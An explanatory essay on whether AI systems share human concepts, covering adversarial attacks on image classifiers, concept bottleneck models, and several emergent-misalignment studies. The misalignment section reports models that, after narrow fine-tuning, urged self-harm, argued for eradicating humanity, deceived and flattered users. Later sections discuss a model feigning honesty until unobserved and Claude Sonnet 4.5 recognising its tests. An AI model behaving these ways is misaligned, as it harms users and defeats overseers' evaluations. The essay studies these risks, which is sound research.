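Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that image classifiers differ from people partly because they learn from single, sharp, still pictures. Our eyes move constantly and see the same object with varying blur. Their classifier receives several versions of each picture together. For pictures 32 pixels wide, the versions were 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes in contrast and colour.

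The classifier also combines predictions from its intermediate layers. An attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car may leave earlier layers still predicting dog. The rule for combining the predictions ignores the very highest scores for each category, so an error in one layer can't determine the answer.

Averaging helps explain why attacks on such a classifier often look meaningful to people. Reducing a picture from 32 pixels wide to 4 replaces each 8-by-8 block with roughly the average of its 64 pixels. Random changes to those pixels mostly cancel, leaving about an eighth of their original size (√64 = 8), while a change that darkens the whole block survives in full. An attack that has to work at every resolution therefore needs to alter large shapes, which people also notice. In an example from *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an attack turns a cloud into a mountain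 by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow.

The first results were impressive. Under a standard attack that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the classifier correctly classified about 72% of pictures in a set with ten categories and 48% in a set with a hundred. It had not been trained on attacked pictures.

These results did not hold up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code and measured 62% and 48% accuracy under the standard attack. A stronger attack reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. An attacker normally finds a harmful change by following the slope of the classifier's score, but the classifier's added randomness and combining rule made that slope so jagged that the standard attack got stuck. To overcome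 this, Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random versions, designed the attack on a copy of the classifier that used a simple average, and applied it to the original.

Zhang and colleagues' first evaluation also contained an error. It allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the limit, as Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort found that attacks within the limit often still made sense to people. Zhang and colleagues saw some that made sense and others that looked meaningless.

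A classifier can therefore be easy to fool even when many attacks on it look like sensible changes. This weakens the case in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which uses the method as its main example of a design change that produces human-like visual concepts. The method probably brings the classifier's features closer to ours, but a large mismatch remains.

### Robust classifiers that still disagree with people

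A more dependable defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the classifier and train it to give the right labels anyway. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether classifiers trained this way categorize pictures as people do. They searched for pictures on which two such classifiers confidently disagreed, so that one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. An image generator made the pictures, which kept them recognizable. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

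People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, while each of the four classifiers predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because the two compared on each picture always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The average therefore doesn't show that they were guessing. But all four scored close to it, whereas a classifier with human categories would have matched the human answer in most of its disagreements.

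The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers had something in common with human vision, but their resistance to attacks had not given them human categories.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the size of the remaining gap. They altered random noise until a classifier assigned it a label, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They then measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting pictures varied. For small colour pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers, a standard classifier's pictures varied in about 3,060 directions, while natural photographs from one category varied in about 10. If each direction allowed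 only two settings, 10 directions would give 1,024 pictures and 3,060 would give about 10^921.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to accept pictures that varied in fewer directions. But even the most robust accepted far more than the photographs covered, and only their narrowest categories produced pictures that began to look right to people. People also recognize cartoon cats and cats on a badly tuned television, so using photographs to represent human concepts probably overstates the gap. Still, people wouldn't accept the noise that the networks did.

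### Building human concepts into a model

A model trained on judgements can represent things in any way that produces matching answers. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, must use a list of concepts that people chose. To identify birds, for example, the first part of the model gives each picture a score for every concept on the list, such as 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "long beak". The second part predicts the species from these scores alone. The builders train the model on pictures labelled with both the concepts and the species, and penalize errors in either. If an expert sees that the wings are brown, she can change the score for "black wings" to 0, and the second part will make a new prediction.

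The main problem is leakage, where a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.97 for crows and 0.93 for blackbirds. Both scores count as "yes", so the model passes any test of whether it recognizes black wings. But the part of the model that predicts species from concept scores can use the difference to distinguish the two birds.

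Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition formally. If C is the true label for a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it and Y is the species, the concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is the information, in bits, that one variable gives about another. If crows and blackbirds are equally common, knowing that a bird has black wings gives no information about which of the two it is. The model's score gives one bit, which is enough to settle it.

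Builders can reduce leakage by training the two parts separately, so that the second never influences the first. This lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. For instance, a model can't reliably identify reptiles if the list doesn't include "scales". In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison on pictures of birds, shorter lists hurt accuracy most in the models that limited leakage. The paper concludes that some leakage is acceptable if the model still uses the concepts correctly when an expert supplies them, and that builders should train it to do this.

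This is a good argument for a tool that experts can correct, but it is less helpful for finding out which concepts the model uses, because the listed concepts no longer fully explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain them either. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage could make expert corrections unreliable in situations unlike the training data.

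Researchers have begun to measure the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses one score for leakage about the task and another for leakage between concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes its own measure and tests it mainly on synthetic data, so its performance on real data is less certain.

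### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model would need a far longer list of concepts than a bird classifier. One way to avoid writing that list is to have the model build its internal states from a fixed set of codes that it learns without human labels. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results for this approach come from relatively small models and few tasks.

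Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used labels on a large scale. Their company, Guide Labs, built a pipeline that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and marked where they occurred in over a trillion tokens of text. They then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Before it chooses a word, the model rewrites its internal state as the sum

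h = k + u + ε,

where k comes from the labelled concepts, u from a much larger number of unlabelled ones that the model forms itself, and ε is whatever remains. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum of contributions from the three.

The extra machinery makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. According to its developers, Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They also report that the labelled concepts fitted their descriptions better as they increased training computation about a thousandfold.

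Leakage is a danger here too, because training the model to predict words pushes extra information into its concept scores. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's scores with the correct labels, always at first and less often later.

The match with human concepts is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, one of the developers' measures, the share of each prediction that comes from concepts, counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. If the labelled concepts contribute 2 units, the unlabelled ones 7 and everything else 1, the share is 90%, although human concepts account for only 20%. Second, the bottleneck comes after the main network, so the model could reach a conclusion using its own concepts and convert only the result into human ones, as an accountant might do a calculation in dollars and convert the total into euros.

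### Changing human concepts instead

When an AI has a useful concept that people lack, it may be better to teach the concept to people than to train it out of the AI. Chess grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a companion paper on teaching people machine concepts, and Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose new words for such concepts.

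A language model stores each word as a learned list of numbers, so builders can add a word by training one new list on examples of the concept, without changing the rest of the model. People could then use the word in requests and learn its meaning from the replies. Such words could help with concepts like "prompt injection", which have no single word in a model's vocabulary. But examples alone can't settle what a new word means, which is the problem Quine illustrated with "gavagai".

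People usually deal with such differences by talking, and Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, want AI systems to support this. Suppose someone asks an AI to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. "Make it less childish" may not help, because it could refer to the colours, the lettering or the pictures.

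In their framework, the AI would show how it had interpreted the request by listing the features that matter, the preferred value of each, how they depend on one another, and which take priority. The person could then add "amount of text", or say that the poster should resemble a museum display rather than a birthday invitation. The person and the AI need to agree only well enough for the task.

Their examples, from teaching materials, programming and essay writing, show how such repairs could work but not how often they would succeed. Subramonyam and colleagues also don't assume that the displayed interpretation reveals the AI's internal state. That interpretation could be as misleading as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers. The person also has to notice that something is wrong, which is easy with a poster but much harder with a plan whose results will take years to appear.

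### Passing the test without sharing the concept

Training a model to score well on a measure of human-likeness may teach it to do so while reasoning differently from humans. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever improves the score, and sharing human concepts may be only one of several ways to improve it.

Suppose half of all models have the human version of some concept. All of these models pass a certain test, and so do 10% of the others. If a model passes, the chance that it has the human concept is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Now suppose the builders train every model on the test until it passes. Unless this training also changes the models' concepts, the chance falls back to 50%, so passing is no longer evidence that a model has the human concept.

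This is most likely when the human concepts leave out information that the model needs for its task. The classifier of crows and blackbirds can become more accurate by encoding the species in its score for black wings, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the list also included a concept that separated the two birds. It is also likely when the measure covers only a small part of what the model does. A reward for writing in one language, like the one DeepSeek used to train R1, can make reasoning easier to read without ensuring that the words have their usual meanings.

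There are several ways to detect it:

- Researchers can keep some tests out of training. The gains that Muttenthaler and colleagues found on other tasks are evidence of this kind.
- They can change a concept inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as a person would expect, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider" and "ant".
- They can remove the detail that might carry hidden information. If a bottleneck model can no longer tell crows from blackbirds after someone rounds every score to 0 or 1, the decimals were carrying the species.
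- They can search for cases where the model and people disagree, as Reznik and colleagues did, since random examples may contain very few.

A weak search for failures can give false reassurance. The classifier that used several resolutions seemed robust until Zhang and colleagues found a better attack. Researchers who change concepts inside a model also test only the concepts they think to change, so the model could still be reasoning in other ways they haven't tested.

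### Would a match last?

If an AI keeps learning, builders need its concepts to keep matching human ones as it trains further and becomes more capable. The Guide Labs study is somewhat encouraging about capability, because the labelled concepts fitted better in larger training runs. But every run in the comparison used the concept labels throughout, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards. The study therefore suggests that builders can maintain a match while they keep training for it, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they stopped.

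Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their models on new tasks by training a simple classifier on the models' fixed representations. This shows that the human-like representations were useful, but not whether they would stay human-like if the whole model kept learning. A direct test would be to train such a model further on an unrelated task and then repeat the odd-one-out questions. For a bottleneck model, researchers could remove the penalty for wrong concepts, continue training and measure how fast leakage grows.

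If the match weakened, builders could keep training on human judgements alongside the new task, or penalize changes to the human-like representations. Both methods would probably slow the learning of better concepts as well as worse ones. They also work only for concepts that people can label. For example, nobody could have labelled chess positions by the concepts behind AlphaZero's solutions before the grandmasters had studied those solutions.

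## Are human values among the concepts an AI would share?

People agree fairly well about which things are trees, and an AI with a wrong concept of a tree will usually make a bad prediction eventually. If it takes a young oak for a shrub, it will be badly wrong about the plant's height in thirty years. A wrong concept of consent may never produce an error of this kind. Suppose two patients sign the same form for the same operation. One understands the risks, and the other signs because her employer has threatened to dismiss her. An AI could predict both operations perfectly, and even predict that the second patient will complain, without drawing the line between consent and coercion where we do, because the physical facts don't determine how much pressure is too much.

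The concept of harm covers a stabbing, a lie and an unfair dismissal, which have almost nothing physical in common, but usually not a surgeon's cut. So if an AI shares our concepts of trees and electrons, that is only weak evidence that it shares our moral concepts. Yudkowsky expects the worst match on concepts that depend on the thinker, and he includes human values among them. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives two reasons to agree. Much of what people value is their own experience, such as delight or the absence of pain, and people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wants less blue in the universe, its goal refers to the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

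### The things people value, and how they value them

Wentworth distinguishes the things people care about, such as liberty, from human values themselves. He once estimated a 70% chance both that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later raised this to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

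Suppose a curfew would prevent ten assaults a year and keep 50,000 people at home every night. Its supporters and opponents must have much the same concepts of assault and liberty, or they couldn't argue about it. They disagree about how much liberty to give up to prevent assaults. An AI could share every concept in the debate and still not know which trade-off people would accept, or why liberty matters to them.

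Wentworth considers cultural variation the main kind of argument against values being natural. If people with similar brains on the same planet settle on different trade-offs, the world probably doesn't determine those trade-offs. One critic expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold for most things but fail for morality, because there may be infinitely many valid moralities. Another writer replied that the world might still determine the set of possible norms, but not which ones to choose. If so, an AI could understand what promises and punishments are and still disagree with us about when to break a promise or impose a punishment.

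Human moral ideas may also depend on what kind of animal we are. In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a commenter argues that moral instincts evolved because people are intelligent primates who cooperate in large groups, mostly with non-relatives. Human cultures would then converge on a concept of "good" that an intelligent species with the social life of ants might lack. The commenter appeals to evolutionary psychology but cites no studies, so this is only a plausible hypothesis. But even a defender of natural abstraction in the same discussion guesses that "good" as people know it isn't a natural abstraction, though it might be for a system that has to predict people.

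### Predicting people and caring about them

An early AGI will probably have to predict people constantly, which gives it a reason to represent their values even if those values are accidents of evolution. It is much easier to guess what a shopper will buy from what she wants than from the state of her neurons. A commenter on Yudkowsky's views extends this to values that people don't have yet. As he watches his young cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will care about after more experience and thought. Similarly, someone predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem does better if she knows the right answer. An AI might therefore represent even the values that people are trying and failing to put into words.

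Another commenter objected that people's actions often don't match the values they profess. The reply was that a good predictor needs to represent both the values people profess and the values they act on, because what people believe about their own values also affects what they do. A smoker who says she values her health may buy cigarettes and nicotine gum on the same day. The objector accepted this, but doubted that either kind of value gives consistent answers, even for one person, in situations far from ordinary life. If people have no settled view about the rights of a copied mind, for example, an AI can't learn one by predicting them.

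The argument from prediction also shows only that an AI would have a model of human values. The commenter who makes this argument sees little reason to expect that model to shape the AI's own values in a way we would like. Another participant compares such an AI to an actor who plays a serial killer convincingly without feeling any urge to kill. An agent can use a concept to classify things without being motivated to act on it. People, for example, understand complete selfishness and complete altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic.

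Having a concept may still make the matching motive more likely. In an essay on whether alien AIs could be safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that AIs trained on human text have to learn early what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean, so these concepts are available when later training shapes what the AI does. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't shape humans to aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. But Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look strange to us if we understood them.

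### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 experiment suggests that language models connect many kinds of bad conduct. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they briefly trained it further on new examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for code, answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

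*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The models therefore seem to have responded to something like the intention behind the code.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a more general test. But of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly worse in both training runs. The paper also cites an earlier result of 0% for Qwen3-32B. Models that behaved better at the start tended to worsen more, perhaps because they had more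 room to do so.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets, including insecure code, wrong mathematics and bad financial advice. After insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight original questions was 0.00. The researchers also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on about 3,200 other test items. If a model shows a behaviour in a share r of its answers before training and r′ afterwards, they define the shift as

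Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The table shows shifts averaged over all the datasets, so it reflects how susceptible each model is to narrow training in general, not just to insecure code. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
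| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Size doesn't explain these differences. Ministral-3-14B also lost about seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method could change the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may be why the model hardly changed. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

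### Is there one concept of bad conduct?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same broad effect in GPT-4o after training it on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also found the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini after reinforcement learning in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. A few scores could hardly teach a model to group robbery with bad medical advice, but they could point to a grouping the model already had, like a child's first few examples of a word.

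They looked for this grouping inside GPT-4o with a tool that breaks a model's internal states into about 2.1 million features. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest was one they named the "toxic persona", which normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

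Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. The models may therefore have learned from human writing that characters who do one kind of bad thing tend to do others.

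Different kinds of bad advice also seem to affect the same parts of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five had been chosen at random, the expected number of heads shared by all three would be about 0.001.

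Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. On nine test questions, the share of misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. The copies all started from the same model, so this doesn't show that models with different origins would share such components.

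Emergent misalignment also illustrates the difference between concepts and motives. After o3-mini was rewarded for giving wrong advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Since the model described its role as bad, it appears to have kept a concept of bad conduct even though the training changed how it behaved.

### What else could explain the effect

The effect might be ordinary generalization from similar examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 questions were to the training examples in the original model's internal states. The closer a question was, the more misaligned the answers became after training. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so distance would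 probably predict the answer to a single question less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

Li and colleagues also looked for the direction in a model's internal states that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions found after medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions found after medical and insecure-code training had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%. These results are hard to explain if medical and insecure-code training simply strengthen one concept of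 badness.

The researchers also reject the idea that these models have acquired a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, distance from the training data had almost no relation, on average, to how bad the answers were. But the models differed widely, and for Olmo the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction, almost the same as the −0.65 after training on insecure code. Distance also doesn't explain why answers to nearby questions become malicious instead of, say, careless, so the model still needs some association between insecure code and malice.

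That association could involve several concepts. Many of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found relate to sarcasm, and different training data strengthened different features. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Human vices also vary separately, since a cruel person needn't be a flatterer. These results are evidence against a single scale from good to bad, but they are consistent with a human-like family of moral concepts.

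The effect may also come partly from losing a good character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that become weaker during the harmful training. Restoring some of them made the models behave well again, although suppressing them in the original model often caused little misalignment.

Other results suggest that the change is less general than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers seemed aligned in standard tests, but instructions related to coding brought the misalignment back. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Most of this recovery came from a difference in the length of the training answers, and it was no longer immediate once the researchers evened out the lengths. Wang and colleagues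 reported a similarly fast recovery after 120 examples of secure code, so it is worth checking whether answer length played a part there too.

The experiments make it likely that large language models have learned to associate many of the acts people call bad with one another. This association probably comes from human stories, so it is much stronger evidence that an early AGI would share our moral concepts than that an arbitrary agent would. The experiments also rely heavily on crude cases, like robbery and poisonous advice. A model could group these as we do and still differ from us on subtler ones, such as whether a frightened patient has consented.

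### Claude 3 Opus and the concept of goodness

The behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus has led some people to believe that training can find a general, and possibly natural, concept of good. The May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* considers what would follow if they are right and if they are wrong. If the concept is natural, a sufficiently capable learner trained on human data should arrive at something close to goodness, and the match should hold when the stakes rise. People trying to align such an AI might even pull it away from goodness towards narrower goals of their own.

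The alternative is that the concept matches ours only for a certain range of data, designs and training methods. Opus might then be genuinely good in its present role but have a concept of goodness that differs from ours in cases nobody has tried. An AI that searched hard for the best plan by its own standard could find those cases. The author doesn't know which possibility is true, and warns that they can look the same for a long time, because Opus would behave well in ordinary conversations either way.

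They make different predictions about what happens under strong optimization. In vision, the essay's test is whether people can still recognize the result, as they could when an attack turned a cloud into a mountain. Researchers could apply the same test to goodness by asking a model to rate proposals for running a care home, then finding the one it rates highest out of a hundred, ten thousand and a million. People who hadn't seen the ratings would then judge each winner by studying its likely consequences.

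If the model's concept is natural, people should keep approving of the winning proposals as the search gets stronger, and any disagreements with the model's ratings should resemble those people have with one another. If the concept matches ours only within a narrow range, people's approval should eventually fall while the model's ratings keep rising, as with the unbearable chair that scored 99 for comfort. A fall in approval would be clearer evidence than continued approval, which might only mean that the search was too weak or that the winning proposals had misled the judges. Researchers would therefore also need to try some proposals on a small scale and see how the residents fared.

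Comparing different learners would provide separate evidence. One reader of the essay suggests training one learner on another's judgements and checking whether both judge new cases the same way. To test the concept of goodness, the models should differ in design and learn from the writings of different cultures. They would still all have learned from people, so a harder test would use agents that had never seen human text and had learned only to cooperate with one another. If they treated an agreement made under threat differently from one made freely, that would suggest that part of our concept of consent doesn't depend on being human.

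## What does each outcome imply for the feasibility of alignment?

Even if an AI's concept of consent matched ours in every case, the AI might not care whether anyone consented. Alignment means making an AI reliably act as people want, and a shared concept is only part of what that takes. How much work remains depends on the outcome, and on which of four things the builders are trying to achieve:

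- Interpretability: people can read the AI's reasoning well enough to notice a bad plan.
- Instruction-following: the AI does what a person means by a request.
- Value learning: the AI has human values as its own goal, so it acts well even without instructions.
- Corrigibility: the AI lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, even when this stops it from reaching its goal.

| | Shared outcome | Shareable outcome | Unrelated outcome |
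|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Researchers can find most human concepts inside the AI | They can find the concepts that training put there, but must check that these still mean the same thing | Readings work in familiar cases and fail in new ones |
| Instruction-following | The AI can represent what people mean, but builders must make it act on this | Reliable only for requests whose concepts the builders trained | The AI acts on its own version of the request |
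| Value learning | Possible if values themselves are among the shared concepts | Limited to cases that people can judge | Out of reach unless builders can convey a very long translation |
| Corrigibility | The AI probably has the concept, but builders must still target it | Builders can train the concept, but will find it hard to test | Possible only if the concept is simple enough to translate |

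### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers what would happen if companies just kept training larger models and using whatever seemed to work. He thinks they might get an aligned AI this way, in four steps.

First, developers train a model to predict a large amount of data. A model that predicts people well must contain information about their values, but that isn't enough for alignment. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain the same information, and nobody would know which part of it represented the person's values.

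Second, the model learns a simple representation of human values. Image networks often represent trees with a single neuron or a single direction in their internal states, though their developers didn't design them to. Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that values may be part of it, as a branching pattern is part of a tree. He put the chance of a simple representation at about 70%, though he later said this figure was about the things people value.

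Third, developers train the model on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. Raters get tired and can be fooled, so the rule that fits their ratings best is "give the answer the rater will prefer". But the model already has a concept of human values, and using it may be the easiest way to get good ratings.

This step works only if the data are good enough to lead the model to human values, but not good enough to reveal the raters' faults. Suppose "give the answer people really want" is 50 bits shorter, in the model's terms, than the rule about raters. The two rules disagree on 2% of questions, and 10% of ratings are the wrong way round by accident. For an ideal learner, each rating of a question on which the rules disagree provides an average of

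0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits

of evidence for the rule about raters. About 20 such ratings would cancel the 50-bit advantage, and the model would receive that many in its first 1,000 ratings. If 40% of ratings were accidentally wrong, it would take about 21,000. But the extra noise would also make it harder for the model to reject other wrong rules, and Wentworth warns that the right amount of noise may not exist.

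Fourth, developers try many training methods and keep the AIs that seem to do what people want. They might hit the right conditions this way without understanding them. If the second step succeeds, Wentworth gives the rest a 10–20% chance, which makes about 10% overall. He most expects trial and error to fail by selecting AIs that only seem to work. An AI could seem to work without intending to deceive anyone, for the same reason that a model can learn to please raters.

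He puts the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody would be sure it was aligned. But he considers this path unusually good if it works. An AI that pursued roughly the right values would try to pass them on, while one that only tried to look good would probably design a successor even better at looking good.

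Since 2020, developers have turned text predictors into helpful assistants partly by training them on human ratings. This shows that the third step can produce good behaviour in ordinary cases. But today's chatbots tend to flatter their users, as one would expect if they had learned some of the raters' weaknesses along with their values.

*Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* suggests a less ambitious version. If ordinary training made an AI only partly aligned, builders could add safeguards, such as corrigibility, limits on its impact, or training it not to pursue any goal too hard.

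### Retargeting the search

Builders could also choose the concept themselves instead of hoping that training selects the right one. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes a strategy he calls retargeting the search. It assumes that the AI's concepts are natural enough to express what people want, and that the AI plans with a general search process that can pursue many different goals. The builders would then follow three steps:

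1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Change the search's goal to that concept.

A satnav works like this, since its map and route-finder stay the same when someone enters a new destination. Wentworth expects that, in practice, builders would have to write the target as a combination of the AI's concepts and repeat the procedure regularly during training. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

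Some researchers doubt that an AI would have a search process of this kind. The main objection in the debate *Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on Retargeting the Search* is that search takes a lot of computation, so training will favour shortcuts suited to particular tasks. For example, the chess program Stockfish relies on rules for judging who is winning and on tables of solved endgames. Both would be nearly useless if someone changed its goal to owning as many pawns as possible.

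Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a rough guide, whichever exit they want. People can also take on very different tasks, as when an employee finds housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then arranges to ship books abroad before Christmas.

But taking on a task is different from acquiring a new purpose. One critic points out that a person can easily decide to spend ten minutes on a maths problem, but no small change to her brain would make her give up everything else for it, because her values are spread across many habits, feelings and principles that would soon override the change. If an AGI's values are spread out in the same way, there may be no single place to write a new goal.

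*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes that builders get around this by interpreting only the AI's model of the world and adding their own search process. They would no longer need to find the AI's goals, but they would need to understand much more of its ontology.

Another objection is that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while other methods can use poor ones. In a debate, for example, two AIs criticize each other's proposals in front of a human judge. One AI might point out that neurons associated with dangerous viruses are active in the other. The judge could act on this without being able to find or replace the other AI's goal.

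### Why a shared concept might not become the goal

The targeting problem is that an AI may have the right concept and still pursue something else. In his comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in a direction its builders choose, even if there is a fairly short translation between its concepts and ours. He suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about this than about ontology. But Wentworth also doubts that ordinary training can do it, and gave retargeting the search as an example of what might work instead. Wentworth also expects the most dangerous systems to come after one more advance as large as the transformer, so today's training methods may not be the ones used to build them.

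*The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that an AI's concepts could correspond to what we care about but be very fuzzy. For instance, an AI might have a concept of harm that clearly covers poisoning a rival company's staff but doesn't clearly include or exclude putting the company out of business. Giving the AI the goal of avoiding harm, as it understands harm, wouldn't settle whether it should avoid putting the company out of business.

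Sharing human concepts could also make it easier for an AI to deceive people. Suppose developers reward honesty. A model that has a different goal could still get the reward by acting honestly until nobody is checking, but it would have to predict what the developers count as honest. A model with only a crude concept of honesty would probably make mistakes that the developers noticed.

On the other hand, a model that has the right concept has less reason to adopt a crude substitute as its goal. A shared ontology therefore makes a model less likely to adopt a substitute by accident, but more able to pretend successfully. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, since this depends on how training selects a model's goals.

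Some models can already tell when developers are testing them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests. But the model could recognize the tests, which makes the score weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal.

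### The diamond in the vault

If human concepts are shareable but don't arise by default, builders need a training method that produces either those concepts or a translation into them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. The standard example of this problem, usually called ELK, is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

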